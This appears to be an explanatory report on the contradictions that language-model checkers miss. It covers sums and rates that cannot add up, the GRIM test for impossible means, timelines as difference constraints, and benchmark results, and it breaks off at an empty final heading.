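# Quantitative, temporal and spatial contradictions that language models miss when checking text

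## What a constraint conflict is and how models check for one

A constraint conflict is a set of statements that cannot all be true because together they break a rule of arithmetic, time, space or physics. Often no sentence in the set denies any other, and a reader notices the trouble only after doing a sum, putting some dates in order or working out a journey. A language model, or a system built on one, that looks for contradictions in a text is a checker, and the work it has to do depends on the kind of contradiction. Here are three about one girl's age:

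- "Marta turned six in 2010." "Marta did not turn six in 2010."
- "Marta turned six in 2010." "Marta turned nine in 2010."
- "Marta turned six in 2010." "Marta turned twenty in 2021."

Suppose a text says that Marta turned six in 2010. If it also says that she did not turn six that year, the contradiction is an explicit negation, in which one statement denies the other in words. If it says that she turned nine that year, the contradiction is a direct mismatch, in which two sentences give different values for the same thing. If it says that she turned twenty in 2021, the contradiction is a derived conflict, a constraint conflict that appears only after at least one calculation or inference. Eleven years separate 2010 from 2021, so she would have turned seventeen in 2021, not twenty. The calculation relies on a background premise, an unstated fact or rule on which a conflict depends. Here,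 the premise is that a person's age goes up by one each year.

### Impossible only together

Each of the sentences about Marta could be true on its own, but together they conflict. In general, a set of statements S is in conflict, given a set of background premises B, when no situation makes every statement in S and every premise in B true at once.

The words "given B" matter because a wrong premise can create a conflict or remove one. In *Finding contradictions in text*, the linguist Marie-Catherine de Marneffe gives annotators a sample explanation of a contradiction. One text has a group travelling west to Mosul, and the other has the group coming from Syria, "which is to the east of Mosul". Syria is actually west of Mosul, so the group coming from Syria would travel east, and the texts do conflict. If the printed premise were true, the group would travel west, as the first text says, and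 there would be no conflict.

Premises also differ in how firm they are. De Marneffe's annotators mark a contradiction when two passages are very unlikely to both be true. She rejects a stricter standard, which requires that no possible world make both true, as too narrow for practical use. In one case, a text reports that the Iranian politician Shapour Bakhtiar and his secretary "were found with their throats cut in August 1991", while another says he died in 1989. Both could be true if the bodies had lain undiscovered for more than eighteen months. The guidelines call that implausible for a man with a secretary and count the pair as a contradiction. That seems right, but the premise is a rule of thumb about whose absence gets noticed. It is less firm than the premise in the example of Marta's birthdays, where no such explanation could make both statements true.

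### Conflicts that need three statements

Removing every statement that plays no part in a conflict helps show where the conflict lies. This leaves the smallest conflicting set, which He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, call a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Its statements conflict as a whole, but dropping any one of them leaves the rest compatible. Marta's set has two statements, but a set can have more. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give the example of a train that arrives either at 8 AM or at 9 AM, does not arrive at 8 AM and does not arrive at 9 AM. No two of these statements clash, so a checker that compares them in pairs can judge every pair correctly and still miss the conflict.

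A model's consistency rating for two statements can sometimes hint at a conflict that involves a third. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT rated the consistency of pairs drawn from three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT sometimes gave the first and third claims a lowered rating because it detected that the red-sky rule applies to a flat earth. That rating is a mistake, since the two claims are compatible, and it helps only someone who then looks for the blue-sky claim.

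Checking statements in pairs is enough in one common case, when every statement confines the same date to an unbroken range, such as "after March", "before July" or "in the spring". If the range that starts last overlaps the range that ends first, all the ranges share a date; otherwise, those two statements conflict. This rule does not apply to the train example because "8 AM or 9 AM" is a range with a gap in it. In two dimensions, the rule fails even without gaps. Suppose three towns are each 100 km from the other two, and a report places a camp within 55 km of all three. The camp could be within 55 km of any two towns, since 55 and 55 make more than 100, but not of all three, because even the best location, the point equidistant from the towns, is 57.7 km from each.

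In general, the smallest conflicting set has no maximum size. He and colleagues prove that for any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 statements in which every pair is compatible but the statements cannot all be true together. They also describe a chain of claims that works like a row of lamps. Each claim puts a lamp in the same state as the one before it or in the opposite state, and a last claim makes the final lamp match the first. The claims are consistent only if the number of "opposites" is even. When it is odd, every claim is part of the conflict, and removing any one of them resolves it. These are worst cases, built for a proof. In the collections of claims that He and colleagues have in mind, such as passages gathered from many documents for a report, conflicts are often sparse and involve only a few claims.

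### The 2008 typology and the label "numeric"

Researchers usually sort contradictions with a scheme from "Finding Contradictions in Text" (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008). It divides seven types into two groups. A program can often detect contradictions in the easier group without understanding the full sentence, while the harder group requires a precise model of what the sentences mean.

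| Type | Example, from de Marneffe's longer version | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime / is a deterrent to crime | Easier |
| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose a death sentence / only judges can | Easier |
| Numeric mismatch (numbers or dates) | An explosion killed more than 50 civilians / 28 confirmed dead so far | Easier |
| Factive or modal | The bombers had not managed to enter the compounds / the bombers entered | Harder |
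| Structural | Santer succeeded Delors / Delors succeeded Santer | Harder |
| Lexical | A commission said a former minister did nothing wrong / the commission accuses her | Harder |
| World knowledge | Microsoft Israel dates from 1989 and was one of the first foreign branches / Microsoft dates from 1989 | Harder |

Constraint conflicts fall on both sides of this line. The two years in the Microsoft pair are identical, and the statements conflict only if we assume that a company exists for some time at home before it opens branches abroad. In this report's terms, that is a derived conflict about time, though a soft one. The typology lists it under world knowledge, separate from the dates in the numeric row.

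A contradiction labelled "numeric" does not necessarily require calculation. In one of de Marneffe's examples, a beauty queen is 21 years old in one text and 20 in the other. Pielka, Schmidt and Sifa (2023), in *Generating Prototypes for Contradiction Detection Using Large Language Models and Linguistic Rules*, used a rule-based program to produce numeric contradictions, such as by changing "two" to "three" in a picture caption about two women hugging. Neither example tests arithmetic. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), who built the ContraDoc test set in *Understanding Self-Contradictions in Documents with Large Language Models*, define "numeric" as either a number mismatch or a number out of scope. Their example states that all the donors are between 20 and 45 years old, then mentions a donor named Lisa who is 70. This has the same label as a plain mismatch, but it requires a small inference,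 because the reader has to recognize that the age range applies to Lisa and that 70 falls outside it.

Some pairs of numeric claims are labeled contradictions even though both could be true. Under De Marneffe's guidelines, a report that a ferry collision claimed "at least 28 lives" contradicts a report that 100 or more people died in a ferry sinking. A death toll of 120 would satisfy both if they are read literally.

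Labels for real errors have the same problem, because they describe what the error is about rather than the reasoning needed to find it. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) classified 54.7% of 331 inconsistent facts as numerical, 7.9% as temporal and 1.2% as spatial. Of the numerical cases, 42% were off by one, often in a date or a year, and comparing two figures may be enough to find many of these. To know what a score on "numeric" items measures, one has to read the items and check whether the two numbers describe the same attribute.

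### How checkers work

Most earlier research dealt with pairs of sentences, as Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. A sentence-pair classifier takes two passages and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither, a task known as natural language inference. For a document of N sentences, it has to compare N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Documents in ContraDoc average 37.5 sentences, and 38 sentences make 703 pairs. If the classifier wrongly objects to one compatible pair in a hundred, it will raise about seven objections to a 38-sentence document that has no contradictions. If the errors are independent, the chance that it raises none is below one in a thousand. Song and colleagues list this oversensitivity as a problem, along with the amount of computation and the failure to detect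 conflicts that involve three sentences. Comparing triples would cover those conflicts but would take 8,436 comparisons for the same document.

Another kind of checker is a model that reads the whole document at once. Tan and colleagues define its task as deciding whether the text contains an inconsistency and, if it does, listing the sentences responsible. Because the model has every statement in its input, it could detect a conflict among three of them. But it isn't told which sentences to compare, and there are many possible combinations. A study by He and colleagues found that when a model judges a large set of claims at once and removes those it considers wrong, it tends to remove more than necessary.

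For text too large to read in one pass, developers build a pipeline that extracts passages and then compares them. CLAIRE (Semnani and colleagues) checks single facts from Wikipedia, each a short statement that makes sense alone. It searches the encyclopedia for passages relevant to the fact, uses a language model to judge whether any of them contradicts it, and uses the findings to guide the next search. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) applies a longer pipeline to company privacy policies. Three language models extract the statements, filters discard pairs that seem unrelated, a sentence-pair classifier screens the rest, and a panel of three models votes.

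Each step can miss contradictions. In a second run, Brackin also sent the panel the pairs that the original filter had excluded because their wording was too dissimilar. The share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13.0% to 20.3% in the newer of two collections. He was looking for reassurances that a later passage undermines, where both sentences may be literally true, so his figures do not apply to constraint conflicts. Such a filter probably misses constraint conflicts for the same reason, because an age in one paragraph and a date in another may share hardly any words.

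### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose an editor plants 20 contradictions in a stack of reports to test a checker. The checker raises 25 flags, and 15 of them point to planted contradictions. The other ten are false alarms, meaning that the statements in each flag can all be true together. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the checker finds, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real contradictions, which is 15 out of 25, or 60%.

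Precision or recall alone can mislead. In a yes-or-no test on ContraDoc, Li and colleagues measured 97% precision and 8% recall for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The model was nearly always right when it answered yes, but it answered yes so rarely that it missed most of the contradictions.

Precision is easier to measure than recall when errors occur naturally. Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of them, a precision of 52%. They could not measure recall because nobody knows how many of the other 656 facts contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, so they give their estimate of 3.3% inconsistent facts as a lower bound. Planting errors gives researchers a known total for measuring recall, but a checker that finds a genuine mistake by the original writer may be marked as raising a false alarm.

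A checker can also be right that a document contains a conflict but cite the wrong sentences as evidence, so Tan and colleagues score the evidence separately. Their strictest measure, the evidence hit, requires the checker to name every sentence in the reference list. Because a checker could meet this requirement by returning the entire document, they also measure the precision and recall of the evidence. If a conflict involves three sentences and the checker names two of them plus an irrelevant one, precision and recall are both two thirds, while the evidence hit is zero. ContraDoc's reference list contains only the altered sentence in each document, so a model can score a hit there without showing what that sentence conflicts with.

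### Why overseers look for contradictions

A contradiction lets people who supervise AI systems catch an error even when they don't know the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, imagine a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win, so the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and this is clear before the tournament starts, though not which one. Answers that agree with each other may still all be false. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models which apply a concept more consistently also tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes. When a model is confidently and consistently wrong, comparing it with another model may work better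 than searching its own output for contradictions. Gorbett (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measures how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model, which requires no reference answers.

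## Quantities that cannot add up

Most conflicts between quantities break one of a few short equations or inequalities, and the arithmetic is easy. A checker has to identify which figures from different sentences belong in the same calculation and which background premises make that calculation valid.

### Totals, ranges, units and rates

If groups within a whole share no members, their sizes cannot add up to more than the size of the whole. If the groups also cover the whole, their sizes must add up to exactly that size. A hospital with 300 beds cannot have 180 in surgery and 140 in general medicine, because those add up to 320. A table can impose several of these constraints at once. If a researcher sorts patients by whether they took a drug and whether they recovered, the table has two rows and two columns, and each must add up to its own total. A single wrong cell therefore breaks one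 row and one column, and the error is probably in the cell where they cross.

Percentages of one whole follow the same rule with T = 100. If each voter picks one candidate, two candidates cannot get 48% and 57% of the vote. The rule applies only to shares of the same whole. A candidate can win 48% of men and 57% of women because these are shares of different groups, and sales can rise by 150% because the increase is not a part of last year's sales.

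If a text gives a range, no value the range covers can fall below the lower limit or above the upper one. The 70-year-old donor in ContraDoc's numeric category exceeds an upper age limit of 45. An overall average also has limits, even if the text doesn't state them, because it must lie between the lowest and highest group averages. If the day shift averages 36 hours a week and the night shift averages 40, the average for both shifts together cannot be 42.

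Two measurements of the same thing, x in one unit and y in another, agree only if x = ky, where k is the number of the first unit in one of the second. *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair of sentences in which a sea urchin is up to 40 mm across in one and up to 4 cm in the other. These agree because k is 10. In another pair, a hoard weighs 285 kilograms in one sentence and 285 grams in the other, which is a contradiction. A checker that compared only the digits would get both pairs wrong. Some pairs of units, such as kilograms and metres, have no k because they measure different things, so a rope cannot be 12 kg long.

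A rate has to match its numerator and denominator: r = n/d, or 100n/d as a percentage. Suppose a writer reports that a clinic treated 40 patients, cured 24 and had a cure rate of 75%. At least one figure is wrong, because 24 out of 40 is 60%. As in the train example, any two of the three statements could be true together, since 75% of 40 patients is 30 and 24 cures would be 75% of 32 patients.

### 200 staff, 120 in sales and 95 in support

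Suppose a company has 200 staff, of whom 120 work in sales and 95 in support. The two groups add up to 215, which is impossible if nobody does both jobs.

If people can work in both sales and support, the sum counts those who do twice. The total is then 120 + 95 − b, where b is the number who do both, and it cannot exceed 200, so b must be at least 15. The smaller team has 95 people, so the figures are consistent for any b from 15 to 95. If b is 15, every employee works in sales, support or both. If b is 40, the two teams have 175 people between them and the other 25 employees work elsewhere.

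The conflict therefore depends on the assumption that each person has one job. A checker that assumes this without evidence raises a false alarm when enough people do both jobs, while one that always allows for overlap misses the error at a company where each employee belongs to a single department. If the company says elsewhere that ten people work in both teams, the figures conflict again, because 120 + 95 − 10 is 205, which is still more than 200. If the text doesn't settle how many people do both jobs, the most useful report is that the figures are impossible unless at least 15 people do. An editor can then ask the company whether that is the case.

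Other premises can fail in the same way. The 200 might be the headcount in January and the 120 the headcount in December. A number might also be a minimum. Mahendra and colleagues give the example of Charles, who travelled for two hours in one sentence and three in the other. Some readers see a contradiction, while others reason that anyone who travelled for three hours also travelled for two. Mahendra and colleagues treat such pairs as contradictions, but a model that disagrees has not made an arithmetic mistake.

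Checkers do raise false alarms about quantities. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test in which models reviewed research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, reported inconsistencies that did not exist in result values, sample sizes and the counts of a two-by-two table. Larger models missed real contradictions. Of the 13 that human reviewers had found, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one, and the other models found none.

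### Rounding

Expecting parts to add up exactly to the whole also assumes that the figures have not been rounded. If 300 staff are split into groups of 107, 107 and 86, their shares are 35.67%, 35.67% and 28.67%. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 36%, 36% and 29%, which total 101% even though each figure is rounded correctly.

Rounding can explain only a small excess over 100%. Rounding to a whole percentage raises each figure by at most half a point, so the percentages for k separate groups can total at most 100 + k/2. Three groups can reach 101% but not 102%. Rounding also can't explain a printed rate of 28.4% for 17 out of 60, which is 28.33…% and rounds to 28% or 28.3%.

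A careful checker treats every rounded figure as a small interval, so a printed 3.47 stands for anything from 3.465 to 3.475. Statements conflict only if no values in those intervals satisfy the equation that relates the figures. This removes false alarms caused by rounding and can also expose conflicts that a reader would not suspect.

### The GRIM test

Suppose 25 students answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their mean answer as 3.47. Each answer is a whole number, so their total is too, and the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so a mean of 3.47 is impossible.

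Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, turned this into a general check on psychology papers. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. The test multiplies the mean by the sample size, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the sample size again, and rounds to the original number of decimals. If the result differs from the printed mean, the mean and the sample size are inconsistent. In their invented example, 28 students rate how far they believe that pigs can fly, with a reported mean of 5.19. That mean is impossible because the nearest totals, 145 and 146, give 5.18 and 5.21.

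Comparing the wording of the two sentences cannot reveal this kind of conflict, because one gives a number of students and the other an average opinion, which are different attributes. An average of 3.47 also looks as plausible as 3.48. To find the conflict, a checker has to identify division as the right check and then do it.

With N people, L questions averaged into one score and D printed decimals, the test can find errors only if N × L is less than 10 to the power D. For one question and two decimals, that means fewer than 100 people. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a random wrong ending has a 75% chance of being caught. With 75 people the chance falls to 25%, although a paper with six mistyped means would still have only a 17.8% chance of passing on all six. Percentages allow larger samples, because 29.1% is 0.291, a fraction with three decimals.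 Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

They looked at 260 recent articles from three leading journals and could test 71 of them. Of those, 36 contained at least one mean that appeared inconsistent. They asked for the data behind the 21 more serious cases and received data or enough detail to check nine. All nine had reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind the test detects. This is good evidence that the method finds real mistakes, though nobody checked the 15 milder cases against their data.

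Programs can do the arithmetic, and scrutiny's *GRIM* describes a software package that applies the test to both means and percentages. But the package cannot check whether its inputs describe the study correctly. If the 25 students answered three questions and the score is the average of all three, there are 75 answers, and 260/75 rounds to 3.47. If eight students skipped the question, 59/17 also rounds to 3.47. Brown and Heathers made the first mistake in one article, where they treated an average of several questions as the score for a single question, so the means they had flagged were correct. In several other articles, the mean and sample size did conflict, but the mean was right and the sample size was wrong.

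### A benchmark of 28,000 sentence pairs

Mahendra and colleagues tested how well models handle basic versions of these constraints. Each item is a natural language inference problem, which pairs a passage with a sentence that the passage may entail, contradict or leave undecided. Much of the material comes from school word problems. For the arithmetic items, they used ChatGPT to turn a question and its answer into a statement, then replaced the correct number with a random one to make a contradiction. The main set has 18,243 pairs. Another 10,250 pairs put the same numbers into different stories or write digits as words.

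They ran 49 openly available models. Some were sentence-pair classifiers, such as DeBERTa-v3, and others were general language models or models trained specially for mathematics. The language models had between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They had to answer "True", "False" or "Maybe" without seeing solved examples or writing out their working.

| Task | Example of a contradiction | DeBERTa-v3 | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best of all 49 |
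|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Sam had 9 dimes and got 7 more / Sam has 7 dimes | 45% | 65% | 62% | 65% |
| Comparison with "more than" or "less than" | Rasik walked not more than 20 m / Rasik walked 40 m | 69% | 63% | 63% | 69% |
| Which of two is larger | Willy has 1400 crayons and Lucy 290 / Lucy has more | 80% | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Digits and number words | John has seventy six shirts / John has 16 shirts | 97% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
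| Units | A hoard weighs 285 kilograms / 285 grams | 89% | 78% | 85% | 91% |

Most of the better models did well on the task with the shirts example, which is a direct mismatch. The dimes example is a derived conflict, and no model scored above 65% on arithmetic. These percentages exaggerate the gap because guessing is harder in the first two tasks, which include undecided pairs, than in the other three, which do not. A model that always answered "True" would score 42% on arithmetic.

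A fairer comparison is recall of contradictions on the first two tasks, which both have three possible labels. DeBERTa-v3 found 94% of the contradictions that required only a comparison and 52% of those that required a calculation. Its precision was about 61% on both, so a greater tendency to answer "False" doesn't explain the difference. Recall for Google's Flan-T5-XXL fell from 95% to 32%. Recall for Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's general model, fell only from 85% to 77%, but barely half of its contradiction verdicts on arithmetic were right. All eleven models with recall figures for both tasks had lower recall on arithmetic.

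Training on mathematics did not solve the problem. The specialised models beat their general counterparts on arithmetic in some model families and lost to them in others, and many did worse on comparisons and number words. Larger numbers lowered scores for nearly all models, as did irrelevant numbers, which are common in real documents. For example, if Sally has nine orange balloons and four blue ones and finds two more orange ones, the four is irrelevant to how many orange balloons she has.

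Undecided pairs caused some of the worst results. If Sam had nine dimes and his father gave him "more dimes", Sam may or may not have 16 now. Qwen2.5-Math recognised 0.1% of the undecided arithmetic pairs and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognised 5%, while Gemma-2-9B recognised 75%. A model that never answers "Maybe" must call each of these pairs true or false, and every "False" is a false alarm. The checker that assumes one job per employee makes the same mistake, because its verdict also depends on a fact that nobody has supplied.

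The absolute scores are out of date. Large models in 2026 can do sums like nine plus seven, and reasoning models would write out the sum before answering. The task was also easier than checking a whole document, because each model received just the two relevant passages. The comparison between tasks is still useful because, under the same conditions, the same models caught contradictions more often when they only had to compare two numbers than when they first had to work out one of them.

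### How often judges notice a changed number

In related research, *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests whether a model acting as a judge prefers a good answer to a damaged copy. The five kinds of damage are cutting the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names and padding the text with repetition. KC does not report how often the judge noticed changed numbers. The overall accuracy, from 66% in Swahili to 84% in Hindi, pools all five kinds, and only padding has its own figure. The judge preferred the padded copy in 7.5% of English cases and 25% of Hindi ones. A separate figure for changed numbers would have been rough anyway, because the study used one small judge and ten original answers per language, which gave only 40 verdicts on changed numbers in each language.

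*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a model catches changed numbers and other factual errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 inserted one factual error into each of 239 correct answers about meetings, and a checker built on the same model then scored the altered answers against the meeting transcript. The checker caught 44 of 56 changed numbers (79%), compared with 55 of 58 claims changed to their opposite (95%), 93 of 95 statements attributed to the wrong speaker, and all 12 changes to the timing of events.

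An error counted as caught if the checker's score fell to 3 or below out of 5, and every answer with a missed error scored 4. Khairy and colleagues conclude that the checker had noticed a loss of quality in these answers and judged it minor. That may be true of some, but the original answers had scored 4 or 5, so a 4 could also mean that the checker noticed nothing.

In some settings, other errors are harder to catch than changed values. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) compares eight kinds of fault in medical work. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, judges were better at telling faulty versions from correct ones when the fault was a wrong dose, unit, code or patient identifier (scores of 0.83 to 0.93) than when it was a missing step or a misuse of clinical evidence (0.45 to 0.74). Unlike a wrong dose, a missing step leaves nothing in the text to compare.

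Models judge numbers much better when they have the right value available. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to vote on short factual claims. Without any reference text, the majority accepted 43% of claims with a changed number and 12% of those with a changed name. All three models accepted one false claim that gave a baseball player's suspension as 169 games instead of 211. The panel also accepted only 58% of the true claims in the number set, so it was poor at judging numbers in general. When the models received a trusted reference, they accepted every true claim and no false one of either kind.

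Models given the reference could compare 169 with 211 directly, without any calculation. Zhou and Lin also tested 300 self-contradictory claims. The panel accepted 4 of them without a reference and 42 with one. When given a reference, the models had to judge whether the claim was consistent with that text, which a model can do without checking whether the claim contradicts itself.

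## Dates, ages and durations that cannot fit together

Writers rarely date every event. A biographer might give two years and an age, say that one move came before another and that a marriage lasted six years, and leave readers to work out the rest. Each of these statements limits how far apart two events can be, and a program can use the limits to test whether any timeline satisfies them all.

### Timelines as difference constraints

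A difference constraint has the form Y − X ≤ c, where X and Y are the times of two events. It means that Y comes at most c years (or days, or minutes) after X. *Temporal constraint networks* (Dechter, Meiri and Pearl, 1991) showed how to represent and test a timeline with such constraints.

A minimum gap fits the same form with the events swapped, because Y − X ≥ 3 means the same as X − Y ≤ −3. An exact gap needs two constraints, a minimum and a maximum. For calendar dates, Dechter and colleagues add an origin point, O, and measure every date from it. If O is year 0, an event in 2001 comes exactly 2001 years after O.

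| Statement | Constraints |
|---|---|
| The marriage (start S, end E) lasted at most six years | E − S ≤ 6 |
| She moved (M) at least two years after the wedding (W) | W − M ≤ −2 |
| The bridge opened (B) in 1932 | B − O ≤ 1932 and O − B ≤ −1932 |
| The firm closed (F) in 1990 or later | O − F ≤ −1990 |

As Hunsberger and Posenato (2021) note in *Simple Temporal Networks*, this limited form can express deadlines, durations and the order of events. It can't express statements like "She lived in Rome twice as long as in Paris", which compares two durations. That comparison involves four points in time, so it needs a more general kind of inequality.

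### A graduation, a birth and a ninth birthday

Suppose a biographer writes that a woman graduated in 2001, that her daughter was born at least three years later, and that the daughter turned nine in 2010. Let G, B and N be the years of the graduation, the birth and the ninth birthday. Counting in whole years, four constraints matter here:

- N − O ≤ 2010, because the ninth birthday fell in 2010.
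- B − N ≤ −9, because a ninth birthday comes nine years after the birth.
- G − B ≤ −3, because the birth came at least three years after the graduation.
- O − G ≤ −2001, because the graduation was in 2001.

If all four constraints are true, their sum must be true too. Each letter on the left is added once and subtracted once, so the left side totals 0. The right side totals 2010 − 9 − 3 − 2001 = −3. Together, the constraints therefore require 0 ≤ −3, which is false.

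The same calculation can be drawn as a diagram, with a dot for each event and, for each constraint Y − X ≤ c, an arrow from X to Y with weight c. The four arrows form a cycle from O to N to B to G and back to O. Its total weight is −3, which makes it a negative cycle.

The total also shows that the dates are off by three years. The story becomes possible if the graduation moves back to 1998, the ninth birthday moves forward to 2013, or the daughter turned six in 2010 instead of nine. Arithmetic alone does not show which correction is right.

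Any two of the biographer's three statements can be true together. If we ignore the graduation year, the daughter was born in 2001 and her mother graduated in 1998 or earlier. If we ignore the three-year gap, the graduation and the birth both happened in 2001. If we ignore the ninth birthday, the daughter was born in 2004 or later.

The second constraint in the list is a background premise about how ages work, and it depends on the verb. An age in whole years covers an interval, as any rounded figure does. If the daughter "was nine" at some point in 2010, she may have turned nine in 2009, so she could have been born in 2000 or 2001. Both years are too early, so the difference doesn't matter here. But a checker that reads "was nine" as "turned nine" would wrongly report a contradiction for a child born in 2000 who was nine in March 2010.

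Other premises add arrows in the same way. For example, a checker might assume that a mother is at least 12 years older than her child. If that arrow is part of a negative cycle, the checker can name the assumption in its report.

### Why it is enough to look for negative cycles

A set of difference constraints is impossible to satisfy exactly when its graph has a negative cycle. Dechter and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work and give a short proof. The sum above proves one direction, because adding the constraints around a negative cycle always requires 0 to be less than or equal to a negative number.

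Conversely, suppose there is no negative cycle and the constraints put some latest date on every event. Then each event has a shortest route from the origin, where a route's length is the sum of its weights. (With a negative cycle there might be no shortest route, because another trip around the cycle would always make it shorter.) Let each event's time be the length of its shortest route. For any arrow from X to Y with weight c, one way to reach Y is to take the shortest route to X and then follow the arrow, so the shortest route to Y can't be longer than that. Therefore Y ≤ X + c, as the constraint requires, and these times form a timeline that satisfies all the constraints.

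If the statements are compatible, a program that runs this test can print a timeline that fits them. If they conflict, it can print the constraints around a negative cycle that visits no event twice. No smaller subset of those constraints conflicts, since removing any one leaves a chain that some timeline can satisfy. The program can find the cycle without trying every combination of statements. Hunsberger and Posenato list many algorithms that do this in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as events are added.

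Statements with "or" are harder to check. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20 and goes to work by car, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, or by bus, which takes at least 60. Fred goes by car, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, or in a carpool, which takes 40 to 50, and arrives between 8:00 and 8:10. John arrives 10 to 20 minutes after Fred leaves home. John cannot have taken the bus if Fred took the carpool. The bus would get John to work at 8:10 at the earliest. Fred would have to leave by 7:30 to arrive by 8:10 in the carpool, so John would have to arrive by 7:50.

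The other three combinations are possible, although if John takes the bus and Fred drives, the times fit only if John leaves at 7:10 and both men arrive at 8:10. One way to find this out is to test each combination separately, but ten statements with two options each make 1,024 combinations. The train that arrives "at 8 AM or 9 AM" is a small case of the same problem.

### Stories that give only the order

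A timeline can be impossible even if it contains no numbers. For example, a text might say that the trial came before the election, the election before the flood, and the flood before the trial. These events form a cycle, so each would have to come before itself.

Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a test of this kind on 360 short English texts, mostly stories with few dates. They labelled every pair of events in each text with one of 13 relations, such as "before", "during" and "meets" (one event ends as the next begins). Their program translates each label into comparisons between start and end points, then looks for a cycle that would put some moment before itself.

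Of the 360 sets of labels, 32 were impossible. All 640 conflicting triples had the same form: A meets B, B meets C, and A meets C. Since B takes some time, A must end before C begins, so A and C cannot meet. The annotators had apparently treated "meets" as transitive, like "before".

### GPT-4.1 on anachronisms

The biographer supplied all the dates in the graduation example, but a checker often has to remember dates that the text leaves out. A claim that Abraham Lincoln met John F. Kennedy is impossible because Lincoln died in 1865 and Kennedy was born in 1917, though the writer may mention neither year.

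In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, could recognise such impossibilities. In the easier version, each statement involved only one cutoff date. The model had to decide whether a US president could, while in office, have done something that became possible only after a certain year, such as joining a Zoom call. It was given 6, 10 or 20 statements at a time and answered without explanations.

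Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman give its accuracy as 95.0% to 99.8%. Their detailed results include two lower figures, 90.8% and 93.2%, for batches of ten. But all three rows for batches of ten are identical to rows from the harder test, so they were probably copied by mistake. In the other batches, accuracy was between 98.2% and 99.8%.

Some of the listed errors are real, such as accepting that Barack Obama used generative AI as president. At least one looks like a fault in the answer key. GPT-4.1 rejected the statement that Ulysses S. Grant used the White House telephone, and Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman count this as a mistake, although Grant left office in 1877 and they say that the White House had no telephone until 1879.

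In the harder version, the model had to decide whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time. This requires that the last of them was born before the first of them died. Each cell below gives the accuracy for batches of six groups and then for batches of ten.

| Presidents in each group | Every group overlapped | No group overlapped | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 86.6%, 90.8% | 94.4%, 95.0% | 95.0%, 93.2% |
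| Three | 79.7%, 76.6% | 92.9%, 91.2% | 91.0%, 91.4% |
| Four | 62.4%, 65.6% | 95.5%, 93.0% | 85.4%, 88.1% |

GPT-4.1 recognised more than nine in ten of the groups of presidents who had never all been alive at the same time, whatever the size of the group. The decline in accuracy came almost entirely from false alarms. With four presidents in each group, the model rejected more than a third of the groups that had been alive together. If a text contained 100 claims that four presidents were alive together, and 5 were impossible, the model would find nearly all 5 at these error rates and wrongly reject about 34 others.

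Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman attribute the decline to the difficulty of comparing several lifespans, not just to gaps in knowledge. They may be right, but they tested whether the model knew when each presidency began, not when each president was born and died. A group of four requires eight birth and death dates, and one wrong date can change the answer.

Judgments of plausibility can also interfere with answers about dates. In an earlier variant, the question was whether two people could have exchanged letters. For Rutherford B. Hayes and Dwight D. Eisenhower, GPT-4.1 first answered that they could not have met. It then stated that their lives overlapped from 1890 to 1893 and called a meeting chronologically possible but implausible. Eisenhower was a toddler when Hayes died. To remove this ambiguity, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman changed the question to whether the two people's lifetimes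 overlapped.

No reasoning model took the anachronism test, but some were given a related task, putting presidents in order. GPT-4.1 got the whole list right in 36% of trials with ten presidents and in none with 30 or more. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort made no mistakes on lists of up to 43, and neither did Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason at length first. The GPT-4.1 results are therefore probably weak evidence of how well a current reasoning model would do on overlapping lifetimes.

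### Accepting both "before" and "after"

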